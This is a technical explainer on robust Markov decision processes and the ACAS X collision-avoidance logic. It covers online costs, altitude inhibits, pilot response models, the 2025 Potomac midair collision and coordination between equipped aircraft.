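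The added caution also changes decisions earlier in the encounter. With four seconds left and h = −1, the worst-case cost is 0.0741 for waiting and 0.0723 for climbing, so the robust table selects an alert. A table computed from either model alone would select waiting. With three seconds left and h = 0, the robust table still selects waiting, since the cost is 0.130 for waiting and 0.136 for climbing.

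### A different model for every action

The recursion finds the worst model separately for each action, in each state and at each second. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity because the choice of model for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other, just as any allowed width can go with any allowed height in a rectangle. The recursion can therefore treat the intruder as calm if the own aircraft waits and erratic if it climbs, although a real intruder cannot behave this way.

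Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because the worst case with ten seconds left depends only on the costs with nine seconds left, so the computer can still work backwards one layer at a time. If one unknown model had to apply throughout the encounter, the worst choice of model in one state would depend on its effects in all the others.

Satia and Lave studied robust MDPs in 1973, but much of the theory comes from two later papers. Iyengar (2005) showed that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust version if the candidate models are rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, started from the problem that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which engineers often cannot estimate accurately.

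Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why the rectangularity assumption is hard to drop. Without it, even finding the worst-case cost of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The recursion gives the right answer for every possible set of costs only if the set of models is rectangular at least between states.

This weaker form, in which one model must apply to all the actions in a state, is less pessimistic but can make random decisions optimal. In the example with one second left, a system that climbed with probability 2/3 and otherwise waited would have an expected cost of 0.36 under both models, which is lower than 0.415. But pilots and regulators would be unlikely to accept randomly chosen advisories. Grand-Clément raises a similar objection for medical treatment, where random choices are hard to explain to practitioners.

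If the true model is on the list, the robust cost is an upper limit on the policy's expected cost, but full rectangularity may make that limit far too high. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the report that preceded the 2005 article, Iyengar warned that the rectangularity assumption is not always appropriate. A shorter paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguishes a model that is unknown but fixed from one that may change at every step. The fixed version is easier to estimate from data but seems hard to solve, so they solve the changing version and use its cost as an upper limit for the fixed one.

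### Choosing the candidate models

If engineers use a short list of models, computing time grows in proportion to the list's length. They can also use an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst case, the computer sets every probability to its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst next states first.

Intervals can add more pessimism than the engineers intended. Suppose the probabilities of −1 and +1 may each lie between 1/4 and 3/8, and that of 0 between 1/4 and 1/2, the ranges spanned by the calm and erratic models. With two seconds left and h = 0, the worst case for a climb gives −1, 0 and +1 probabilities of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The intruder then tends to drift upwards, which it does in neither original model, and the cost rises from 0.2056 to 0.2106. Nilim and El Ghaoui criticise intervals for this excess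 pessimism and prefer sets of models that fit the observed data well enough. Their method for such sets takes only slightly more computation than ordinary dynamic programming.

Interval MDPs have become a standard tool, partly because software can solve them efficiently. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses them as finite approximations of noisy physical systems and notes that the established verification programs PRISM and Storm include robust solvers. The algorithm in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on each state's value, so users can see how far off the answer might still be.

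A worst-case calculation can also miss an easy improvement. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can move in two ways. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a range of probabilities whose upper limit is that same value. The two are equally good in the worst case, but the second may be better and can never be worse. PRISM did not always select it. A second calculation, which compared only the policies tied in the worst case, corrected this and less than doubled the computing time.

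### A robust table for collision avoidance

In their 2011 report, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried robust dynamic programming on the two-dimensional logic, using three models whose random vertical accelerations had standard deviations of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s² respectively. They first tested the robust table on encounters with noise from 0 to 15 ft/s². Its performance varied less with the noise than an ordinary table's, but it alerted more often.

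They then tested it on the radar-based encounter model.

| Logic | Cost of an alert | Encounters with an NMAC | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | not applicable | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary table | 0.01 | 0.0875% | 93.2% |
| Robust table | 0.01 | 0.0295% | 96.3% |
| Robust table | 0.10 | 0.290% | 83.1% |

At the same alert cost, the robust table had about a third as many NMACs as the ordinary one. Per million encounters, it had 580 fewer NMACs and alerted in 31,000 more encounters, or about 53 extra alerts for each NMAC avoided. With an alert cost of 0.01, one NMAC counts as much as 100 alerts, so the extra alerts were worthwhile by the designers' measure. The robust table's advantage is more convincing because the ordinary table was already the best of those tested on these encounters.

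With the higher alert cost, the NMAC rate fell by a factor of about four compared with TCAS, from 1.13% to 0.290%, and the alert rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The report's text overstates the reduction in the NMAC rate, saying it could be an order of magnitude.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement required robust optimisation. An ordinary table with a lower alert cost would also have alerted more and allowed fewer NMACs. Separating the effect of robust optimisation from that of more frequent alerts would require comparing ordinary and robust tables with equal alert rates.

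### Pilots who may not respond

Worst-case planning is a poor way to handle unreliable pilots. If the list of models includes a pilot who never responds, the worst case for any advisory is that it changes nothing and still incurs the cost of alerting. Waiting then always looks better, so the system never alerts. In the constructed example, with one second left and h = 0, a climb has a worst-case cost of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for waiting. But if one pilot in five ignores the advisory, the average cost of a climb under the original model is 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34, so the system should alert.

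Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer take this second approach in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. In their models, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory starts to do so with probability 1/6 each second, so the delay follows a geometric distribution. Its average is five seconds, the same as the fixed delay in the earlier model. For later advisories, the probability is 1/4 and the average delay is three seconds.

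Under this distribution, about 17% of pilots respond to a first advisory immediately and 16% take ten seconds or more. The most likely delay is zero, which is unrealistic. But the distribution simplifies the model, because the probability of responding does not depend on how long the advisory has been displayed. The model only has to record which advisory is displayed and what the pilot is doing, without a countdown.

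The researchers built two versions, which differ in what happens when the advisory changes:

- In the linear model, the pilot either follows the current advisory or ignores all advisories. A pilot who is descending as advised and is then told to climb has a 1/4 chance of starting to climb at once, and otherwise stops following any advisory. This version has 13 advisory states.
- In the quadratic model, the same pilot has a 3/4 chance of continuing the descent. The state has to record both the displayed advisory and the one the pilot is following. With seven options for each, including "clear of conflict", there are 49 advisory states.

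The linear model's table is 151 MB, smaller than the 263 MB fixed-delay table, whose countdowns require 23 advisory states. The quadratic model's table is 560 MB and took 11.5 minutes to compute, compared with 2.5 minutes for the linear one.

The simplifications affect the advice. The researchers plotted the best actions for two aircraft in level flight when the pilot is responding to a descend advisory. With the linear model, the system never strengthens the advisory in these states, because a pilot who was already descending would then probably stop following it. With the quadratic model, the pilot would probably keep descending, so the system sometimes strengthens the advisory. It also reverses the advisory in more of these states, to allow for a pilot who is slow to abandon the descent.

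### Inferring whether the pilot is complying

With a random delay, the system no longer knows whether the pilot has started to respond. It therefore keeps a belief state over the advisory states and updates it every second from the own aircraft's vertical rate:

> b′(s′) ∝ p(v′ | v, s′) × sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

Here s and s′ are the old and new advisory states, and v and v′ are the old and new vertical rates. The sum predicts what the pilot is doing, and p(v′ | v, s′) measures how well the new vertical rate fits each possibility.

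Suppose the system has just advised a climb, so the predicted probability that the pilot is responding is 1/6. If the measured change in vertical rate is four times as likely when the pilot is responding as when not, the probability rises to 4/9, or 44%. The prediction for the next second is 54%, because a pilot who has not responded may now start. A second measurement with the same ratio raises the probability to 82%. The system then averages the table's costs over the two possibilities, that the pilot is responding or is not, as it does for uncertain positions.

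In a simulated encounter using the quadratic model, the computed logic advised a descent at 19 seconds and strengthened the advisory at 21 seconds. The pilot began to comply at 24 seconds, and by 34 seconds the logic estimated a 95% probability of compliance. The aircraft passed 441 ft apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted six seconds later than the computed logic and failed to prevent a near mid-air collision.

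The filter can only assign probability to explanations in its model, and neither version includes a pilot who manoeuvres against the advisory. If the system advises a climb and the aircraft starts to descend, the best available explanation may be that the pilot is ignoring the advisory and the descent is random. The filter could assign this explanation a probability close to one and predict that the descent is as likely to slow as to steepen. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that the filter may become unstable when the pilot model does not account for the aircraft's behaviour.

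### Testing the pilot models

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested three tables and TCAS on 500,000 radar-based encounters with each of three kinds of simulated pilot. The results table shows NMACs per million encounters, and its last row shows the overall alert rate.

| Simulated pilots | Fixed-delay table | Linear table | Quadratic table | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 58 | 59 | 73 | 113 |
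| Linear model | 140 | 72 | 79 | 269 |
| Quadratic model | 93 | 65 | 67 | 206 |
| Alert rate | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.0% | 47.5% |

The fixed-delay table had 142% more NMACs with the linear model's pilots than with the pilots it was designed for. The linear table performed about as well as the fixed-delay table with fixed-delay pilots (59 against 58), and much better with the linear model's pilots (72 against 140). The standard errors averaged about 10% of the estimates, so only the second difference is meaningful.

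Per million encounters with the linear model's pilots, the linear table had 68 fewer NMACs than the fixed-delay table but alerted in about 14,000 more encounters. That is roughly 200 extra alerts for each NMAC avoided, far more than in the robust-table experiment. These tables were computed with one NMAC weighted the same as 100 alerts, so the improvement in safety alone would not justify the extra alerts, although the linear table also strengthened its advisories less often. The improvement would justify them at the 2013 model's weighting of 400 alerts per NMAC.

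All the simulated pilots behaved according to one of the three models. The results therefore show that the linear and quadratic tables each work with pilots simulated using the other's model, but not that they work with real pilots, some of whom move against the advisory.

### Gaps that remain

Engineers could account for pilots who move against the advisory with a modest increase in the model's size. This would add one state to the linear model for each of the six advisories, bringing the total to 19 and the table to roughly 220 MB. Engineers would also need to estimate how often pilots do this and for how long, and the Boston radar data are only a starting point for those estimates.

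Other gaps take more work to close. Robust dynamic programming varies the probabilities of moving between states, but it cannot add information missing from the states. More noise models would not help with terrain or a third aircraft, because the grid includes neither.

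## Online costs: adjusting the table's answer in operation

Engineers can make the system respond to terrain, or to how long an advisory has been on display, without adding either to the grid. Every second, after averaging the stored costs over the belief state, ACAS X adds an online cost to each action and selects the action with the lowest total:

> selected action = argmin over a of [ sum over s of b(s) × J(s, a) + c(a, m) ]

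The sum is the average table cost, as before. The new term, c(a, m), is the online cost of action a. It depends on m, which is anything the system measures or records that is not in the grid, such as its height above the ground or the number of seconds since the advisory last changed.

Asmar and Kochenderfer use online costs for anything that depends on remembering past events, because it would otherwise need a new state variable. Suppose their 2013 grid included the number of seconds since an advisory last appeared or ended, up to ten. Each advisory state would need 11 versions, one for each of the ten seconds and one for any longer time, so the grid would grow from 15.1 million states to 166 million. Adding height above the ground, with 25 values, would raise the total to about 4.2 billion. At the 2011 table's average of 30 bytes per state, the table would take up about 125 GB, whereas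 online costs need only a short list of numbers and a few timers.

### Costs that persuade and costs that forbid

A finite online cost makes an action less attractive, and an infinite one rules it out. The following made-up example figures are for a system that advised a climb four seconds ago.

| Action | Average table cost | Online cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the climb advisory | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
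| Reverse it to a descent | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
| End it | 0.070 | 0.05 | 0.120 |

Online costs make the system keep the climb when it would otherwise reverse the advisory. If the table cost of keeping the climb rose to 0.100, the system would still reverse, because the online cost of 0.05 is only a twentieth of the cost of an NMAC. If descents instead have an infinite online cost, the system will not advise one even when every other action is almost certain to end in an NMAC. Designers also have to leave at least one action with a finite cost, or there would be no lowest total to select.

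The effect of an online cost depends on the scale of the costs in the table. The cost of an NMAC is 1 in the 2013 report. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013), a thesis dated three weeks earlier, sets it at 0.65 and uses the same online costs. A penalty of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to 5 percentage points of NMAC probability in the report and 7.7 points in the thesis. Engineers who retune the table have to recheck the online costs, even if they do not change them.

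### Keeping advisories steady

Three of the 2013 online costs apply when the system changes an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it. Reversing the advisory or ending it costs 0.05, and any other change costs 0.025. Including its offline cost, a reversal in this period costs 0.058, so if the probability of an NMAC is only 3%, a reversal cannot be worthwhile until the ten seconds are over.

A restart cost of 0.05 applies to any new advisory within ten seconds of the end of the last one. With the ordinary alert cost added, a restart has to lower the probability of an NMAC by more than 5.25 percentage points. The restart cost and the cost of ending an advisory early make the system less likely to switch an advisory on and off as the estimated risk fluctuates. This can be dangerous if an intruder turns back towards the own aircraft just after an advisory has ended, because the system can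 still alert but will wait for stronger evidence.

For the first three seconds after it starts tracking an intruder, the system also blocks every advisory by giving it an infinite cost. Asmar and Kochenderfer included this block to let the trackers stabilise. Averaging over the belief state would make the block unnecessary only if the tracker estimated its own uncertainty correctly, which is hardest with very few measurements. The block matters most when the system detects an intruder late, because two aircraft closing at 600 knots get half a nautical mile closer in three seconds.

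### Limits near the ground

The altitude inhibit costs prevent the system from sending an aircraft into the ground. Each has two limits, one for descending aircraft and one for climbing aircraft.

| Advisory | Cost starts when descending below | Cost ends when climbing above | Online cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any advisory | 900 ft | 1,100 ft | Infinite |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 1,000 ft | 1,200 ft | Infinite |
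| Descend at 2,500 ft/min or more | 1,450 ft | 1,650 ft | Infinite |
| Do not climb | 1,050 ft | 1,150 ft | 0.005 |

Using two limits is called hysteresis. With a single limit at 1,000 ft, an aircraft flying level near that height could gain and lose its advisories every few seconds as the measured height varied. With two, an aircraft that has descended below 900 ft has to climb above 1,100 ft before the system can alert again.

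The altitude limits for descents leave similar amounts of time before an aircraft would reach the ground: 40 seconds when descending at 1,500 ft/min from 1,000 ft, and 35 seconds at 2,500 ft/min from 1,450 ft. "Do not climb" requires no descent, so its extra cost is only twice the ordinary cost of an alert.

The limit on all advisories has a harsher effect. If an aircraft descends through 900 ft with an advisory in force, the system withdraws the advisory, however close the intruder is. This is because "clear of conflict" still has an online cost of 0.05 for ending an advisory early, while every other action now has an infinite online cost.

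Asmar writes that the designers modelled these limits on those of TCAS. ACAS Xa, the variant for large commercial aircraft, still has the same limits as TCAS, according to Wagner's (2026) presentation to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Katz and colleagues write that ACAS X now also uses online costs to fit its manoeuvres to the type of aircraft and to coordinate advisories between equipped aircraft.

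EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) treats the low-altitude limits of TCAS and ACAS Xa together, and also covers restrictions on climb advisories and the suppression of advisories during higher-priority warnings, such as terrain warnings. The known anomalies it lists include false terrain warnings, caused by jammed or falsified satellite navigation signals, that suppress resolution advisories. Each such rule makes the system depend on one more input. The formula above does not average over possible values of m, so if the measured height is wrong, an infinite cost may apply at the wrong time.

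### Waiting for a descent that will not be available

An online cost changes the present decision, but the stored costs still include the benefit of later actions that the system may be unable to take. Suppose, in the constructed example from the section on dynamic programming, that three seconds are left, the intruder is level with the own aircraft (h = 0), and the own aircraft is too low to descend but may still climb. In the 2013 design, this restriction applies to an aircraft that has descended to between 900 and 1,000 ft.

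Adding an infinite online cost to "descend" rules it out but leaves the stored costs of the other two actions unchanged. The table below compares those stored costs with the costs from a new calculation in which descents are never available.

| Action | Stored cost | Cost without descents |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.09125 | 0.128125 |
| Climb | 0.100625 | 0.100625 |

The system waits when it should climb. If it waits, there is a one-in-four chance that the intruder will be slightly above (h = +1) a second later. The stored cost of that state with two seconds left is 0.05, which assumes that the system would advise a descent. Without descents, the best it can do is wait in case the intruder moves away, at a cost of 0.1975. The stored cost is therefore 0.1475 too low, and a quarter of that is the whole error in the cost of waiting. The cost of climbing is correct because the intruder will then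 be level or below, where the system does not need to descend.

The error raises the probability of an NMAC from 1.6% to 7.8%. Adding a fixed online cost to waiting near the ground would not correct it exactly, because the right amount varies from state to state. At h = 0, waiting costs about 0.027 more than its stored value with four seconds left and about 0.037 more with three seconds left.

More generally, because online costs are positive, a stored cost may be too low but is never too high. If all the stored costs were too low by the same amount, the decisions would not change. They change when one action relies more than another on later actions that are penalised, as waiting does here.

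The costs for changing an advisory have a similar effect in the opposite direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system will have to reverse a new advisory within ten seconds. The online cost of the reversal adds 0.005 to the expected cost of alerting now, which is twice the 0.0025 that the table includes for the alert. The stored costs omit this addition, so they make the system slightly too likely to issue an advisory that it may soon have to change.

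One way to reduce these errors is to look one step ahead during operation, which Asmar mentions as a general method for improving a policy computed offline. In the example, the system would calculate the next second's costs with descents already removed. Waiting would then cost 0.101875 and climbing 0.100625, so the system would climb. The calculated cost of waiting would still be too low, because the stored costs from the second after that include descents. On the 2011 grid, the calculation would also involve up to 40 next states for each state and action.

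Another remedy is a second table, computed without descents, for use near the ground. This would at most double the storage. The second table would suit an aircraft that stays low, but it would be too pessimistic for one climbing away from an airport, which will soon be high enough to descend. A complete solution requires height as a state variable, which the designers were trying to avoid.

### Are these just rules again?

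The designers' main argument for online costs is that they leave the table's size unchanged. The average loss should also be small, because the costs for changing and restarting advisories are finite and last only ten seconds, and an airliner spends little of its flight below 1,000 ft. Engineers can also simulate the complete system with its online costs and adjust those costs if the results are poor. Asmar and Kochenderfer report that the team added several online and offline costs in response to this kind of assessment and tuning.

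Simulation reliably catches faults in the online costs only if it covers the situations in which those costs apply. If low-altitude encounters are rare, a fault that affects only them will hardly change an average over a million encounters. Engineers have to simulate these encounters separately and compare the system both with TCAS and with a table computed for the same restrictions. Otherwise they may find that the new system is safer than TCAS but miss that it could easily be safer still.

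A more basic objection is that online costs bring back the hand-written rules that the table was meant to replace. For encounters with a single unequipped intruder, the 2013 design has nine online costs. Four are infinite, and each of these is an if-then rule, such as "if the aircraft has descended below 900 ft, do not alert". No one calculated the trade-off between the NMACs that this rule might allow and the alarms it would prevent. Rules can also interact, which made TCAS so hard to revise.

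The objection is weaker for the five finite costs. The system still weighs them against the risk of an NMAC, and engineers can see how much each one contributed to a decision. They chose the values by judgement, but they chose the offline costs that way too. The infinite costs are harder to defend, particularly when designers copy them from an older system and the original reasons for them may no longer apply.

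### The Washington collision

An altitude limit of this kind was in effect when PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River on the night of 29 January 2025. The regional airliner was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter died. FLYING's *NTSB Urges 'Immediate Action' at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* puts the collision at about 300 ft, based on preliminary data.

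According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner carried TCAS, not ACAS X. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system, but its transponder answered the airliner's radio queries, so TCAS could track it. About 20 seconds before the collision, according to Wagner, TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory. The airliner was below the 900 ft limit for resolution advisories, so TCAS gave none, as its designers intended.

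Pilots learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew had a warning to look for an aircraft in the dark but no instruction to avoid it.

An airliner descending at 700 ft/min, a typical rate on approach, passes 900 ft about 50 seconds before it reaches 300 ft. Resolution advisories are usually issued 15 to 35 seconds before a collision, so for a collision at 300 ft, that entire period falls below the limit.

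The NTSB traces the limit to the technology available when engineers developed TCAS. Under the original limits, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart had triggered resolution advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can prevent many of these alarms without a height limit. But no one adjusted the limits, and ACAS Xa inherited them.

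The collision had many other causes. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) cites failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The helicopter was flying above its route's published altitude, and its crew did not hear part of the controller's description of the airliner's approach. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues 'Urgent' Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic*, even the published altitudes left only 75 ft between the helicopter route and the normal descent path to the runway. That is less than the 100 ft vertical distance that defines an NMAC.

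### Simulations with a lower limit

NTSB investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. Wagner reports three results:

- With ACAS Xa on the airliner, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier than with TCAS.
- When the investigators also lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 ft, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%.
- With a development version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, and the airliner's TCAS limits unchanged, the risk fell by more than 50%.

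The second result is strong evidence that the limit mattered in this accident, but choosing a limit also requires weighing the risk reduction against needless alarms on ordinary approaches. Because a route was only 75 ft from the descent path, a lower limit could have produced resolution advisories for many aircraft whose pilots were keeping apart by eye. An advisory at 400 ft also comes when the crew is busy landing and has little height to spare.

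ACAS Xa may be able to use a lower limit than TCAS because it gives fewer needless alarms. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced the overall alert rate by 65%. Those figures cover many kinds of encounter, so engineers would still have to measure the alert rate at low altitude. The limit is an online cost, so they could test several values, or replace the infinite cost with a finite one, without computing a new table. But the stored costs would still not account for the ground, and the error in the worked example would remain wherever the system could advise a climb but not a descent.

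### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Wagner's presentation proposed two to the FAA on the altitude limits and two on the earlier alerts from ACAS Xa. It also proposed two on the helicopter variant, one to the FAA and one to RTCA, the US body that writes aviation equipment standards.

Changing the limit in ACAS Xa would have no immediate effect, because no airline was using the system when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The US standard had been complete since 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that Europe did not accept, and European acceptance took effect only in March 2025. No rule requires airlines to replace TCAS. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep making existing ones indefinitely.

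Congress concentrated on helping pilots see other traffic. In November 2026, House and Senate leaders agreed in principle to require aircraft that broadcast their position over ADS-B to receive such broadcasts too, a capability called ADS-B In (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). The rules for military aircraft were still in dispute. The Senate Commerce Committee announced a final agreement on 7 December, which also involved the armed services committees of both houses (*Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The deal sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In and includes reforms to military aviation and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026).

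With ADS-B In, the airliner's crew could have had a display showing which way nearby aircraft were heading. The helicopter was not broadcasting over ADS-B, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar. Such displays do not issue resolution advisories, so the ADS-B In requirement would not by itself change what a collision avoidance system may advise below 900 ft.

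## Other equipped aircraft and several intruders

The logic table covers a single intruder that never reacts to the own aircraft. In flight, the intruder may also have a collision avoidance system, and its pilot may be about to climb or descend. There may also be several intruders. ACAS X handles both cases with the same table, plus online costs and a few extra rules.

### Agreeing on a direction

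If two aircraft on a collision course both climb, they may not gain any separation, so their systems have to agree on which one climbs and which one descends. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledged in 2011 that a faster data link might improve coordination, but they designed for the slow one that TCAS already uses.

A system that advises its own pilot to climb sends "do not climb" to the other aircraft over this link, repeats the message every second while the advisory lasts, and then cancels it. Asmar and Kochenderfer know of no failure of this exchange in TCAS operation.

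If both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address is the leader and keeps its choice. The system on the other aircraft, the follower, must comply. The address is just an identification number, so the leader may not be the aircraft with more room to manoeuvre.

In ACAS X, the follower's system complies by adding an infinite online cost to every incompatible advisory and selecting the remaining action with the lowest cost. Asmar gives an example in which both systems select a climb 18 seconds into the encounter. A second later, the follower receives "do not climb", and its lowest-cost remaining action is a descent at 1,500 ft/min.

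This scheme, called forced cooperation, needs no change to the table. But as with the altitude limits, the stored costs were computed as if the system could choose any advisory later on.

### Preventing repeated reversals

In the basic scheme, the follower's messages have no effect on the leader. This is a problem when the follower's system alerts first, because the follower's pilot may already be manoeuvring when the leader's system picks the same direction. In one simulated encounter, the leader's system picked the same direction two seconds after the follower's first advisory, so the follower's system had to reverse. The leader's system later reversed too, and the follower's had to reverse again. The aircraft passed 15 ft apart vertically.

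To prevent this, the designers required the leader's first advisory to be compatible with any advisory the follower has already issued, by giving incompatible ones an infinite cost. With this change, the aircraft in the same encounter passed 340 ft apart. Later incompatible advisories have a cost of only 0.025, so the leader's system can still overrule the follower if the danger is great enough.

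A different problem arises when the aircraft are close in altitude. The table treats the intruder's motion as random, so the leader's system does not account for the follower's response to its own advisory. In another simulated encounter, the leader's system advised a descent and the follower's a climb. As the follower began to level off from a descent, the leader's system overestimated its descent rate. The leader's system reversed its advisory to a climb and later back to a descent, and the aircraft passed 35 ft apart.

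In response, the designers added a rule that for ten seconds after the follower's message changes, the leader's system may not reverse or end its advisory while the two aircraft are within 200 ft vertically. This gives the tracker time to detect the follower's manoeuvre. With this rule, the leader's system strengthened its descent instead of reversing it, and the aircraft passed 385 ft apart.

The follower's system also had its own fault, sometimes withdrawing its advisory when it should have reversed it. If it has advised a climb and then receives "do not climb", the climb gets an infinite cost, and the remaining options are a descent and "clear of conflict". The descent carries the offline cost of a reversal, while the stored cost of "clear of conflict" is too low because it assumes that the system could advise a climb again a second later. The system could therefore choose "clear of conflict"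 with a collision still ahead.

The designers therefore added an infinite cost to "clear of conflict" for the one cycle after a message that forces a reversal.

### How much the online costs help

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested these rules on 500,000 simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft. They ran each encounter twice, so that each aircraft was the leader once. All the simulated pilots responded on time.

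| System on both aircraft | Risk ratio | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X without coordination | 0.0492 | 0.99% |
| ACAS X with forced cooperation | 0.0107 | 0.75% |
| The same, with a cooperative first advisory | 0.0059 | 0.27% |
| ACAS X with all online costs | 0.0033 | 0.24% |
| TCAS | 0.0088 | 0.56% |

Coordination lowered the risk ratio of ACAS X by a factor of 15 without any change to the table. Without coordination, the risk ratio was more than five times that of TCAS. With basic forced cooperation, it was still slightly higher, at 0.0088 compared with 0.0059 for TCAS. This is the fairest comparison of the two underlying logics, because TCAS already requires a cooperative first advisory. ACAS X alerted in 28% of encounters, compared with 53% for TCAS.

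The complete system's risk ratio was 63% lower than that of TCAS, but this advantage depends on the encounters and the tuning. In Asmar's thesis, which used different encounters and costs, the risk ratio was 0.00185 for ACAS X and 0.00254 for TCAS, a reduction of only 27%. ACAS X also induced nearly twice as many NMACs as TCAS. An induced NMAC is one that would not have happened if neither aircraft had carried a system. ACAS X still had fewer NMACs overall because far fewer of those that would have happened without a system still occurred. Asmar notes that the aviation community considers an induced NMAC worse than one the system fails to prevent.

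Airlines will not all replace TCAS at once, so ACAS X also has to work with it. In the report's simulations, mixed pairs had a risk ratio of 0.0037 with ACAS X as the leader and 0.0029 with TCAS as the leader, both well below the 0.0088 for two TCAS aircraft. In the thesis, a mixed pair with ACAS X as the leader had a risk ratio of 0.00259, about the same as its figure for two TCAS aircraft.

### Slow pilots and pilots who do not respond

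Asmar and Kochenderfer then changed the behaviour of one pilot at a time. A slow pilot took seven seconds to respond to a first advisory and five for later ones, instead of five and three. Other pilots did not respond at all. The table shows the risk ratios, including those for a version of ACAS X without the ban on reversals.

| Pilots | TCAS | ACAS X without the ban | Complete ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
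| Both respond on time | 0.0088 | 0.0059 | 0.0033 |
| Leader's pilot is slow | 0.0125 | 0.0128 | 0.0074 |
| Follower's pilot is slow | 0.0115 | 0.0135 | 0.0080 |
| Leader's pilot does not respond | 0.0743 | 0.0392 | 0.0380 |
| Follower's pilot does not respond | 0.0514 | 0.0249 | 0.0289 |

A slow pilot raised ACAS X's risk ratio by about 130% and TCAS's by about 35%. Even so, ACAS X with one slow pilot had a lower risk ratio than TCAS with two pilots who responded on time. Without the ban, however, ACAS X did slightly worse than TCAS when either pilot was slow.

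When the follower's pilot ignores the advisory, the ban raises the risk ratio from 0.0249 to 0.0289, according to the report's table, although the report's text says that the complete system did best in every scenario. The follower's system sends its message whether or not the pilot complies, so the leader's system may have to keep its advisory for ten seconds to allow for a manoeuvre that the follower does not make.

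The ban lowers the risk ratio by about 0.0026 if the follower's pilot responds on time and raises it by 0.0040 if the pilot does not respond. If those were the only two possibilities, the ban would lower the risk overall as long as fewer than about 40% of followers' pilots ignored their advisories. But the tests did not include a pilot who moves against the advisory, as happened at Überlingen, and in that case the ban could do more harm. Asmar's thesis describes a version of the ban that allows a reversal in this case, if the follower is clearly moving in the same direction as the leader's advisory.

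### Why the designers did not solve for both aircraft

In principle, engineers could solve a single MDP for both aircraft, in which each action is a pair of advisories. With 11 actions per aircraft, there would be 121 pairs. This model assumes that both systems know the true state, which they don't. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried an approximate version, and simpler schemes did better. In a more realistic model, each system would have its own noisy view of the encounter and wouldn't know what the other can detect. Finding the best policies for such a model is computationally infeasible in general.

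Asmar tested some alternatives that required less computation. One added the direction of the other aircraft's advisory to the state, so that the table itself would account for the restriction. This made the grid five times larger, with 75.5 million states, but lowered the risk ratio only from 0.00185 to 0.00183.

Another approach was to compute the table for an intruder that follows ACAS X advisories. This lowered the risk ratio to 0.00173 when both aircraft were equipped. But it raised the risk ratio against unequipped intruders by 8% or 25%, depending on how precisely the intruder's transponder reported altitude. The new table also did worse when one pilot was slow to respond or did not respond.

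A third alternative used no messages about advisories. The follower's system looked up the best action from the leader's point of view and chose the opposite. With perfect sensors, the two systems' first advisories were always compatible, and the risk ratio was 0.0086, compared with 0.0563 without coordination. With noisy sensors, the ratio was 0.0348, compared with 0.0548. The noise gave the two systems slightly different estimates of the situation, so they could no longer rely on reaching compatible decisions, an uncertainty that even a simple message such as "do not climb" removes.

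### Coordinating turns

If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, their maneuvers are always compatible. For turns, compatibility depends on how the aircraft approach each other. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to the right. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear.

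ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, therefore has a separate coordination table, which engineers compute by solving another MDP whose actions are the messages "do not turn left" and "do not turn right". The leader's system looks up its own advisory in the horizontal logic table, then looks up the message in the coordination table, which accounts for the aircraft's relative positions and velocities. The follower's system adds a large online penalty to any turn that the message rules out.

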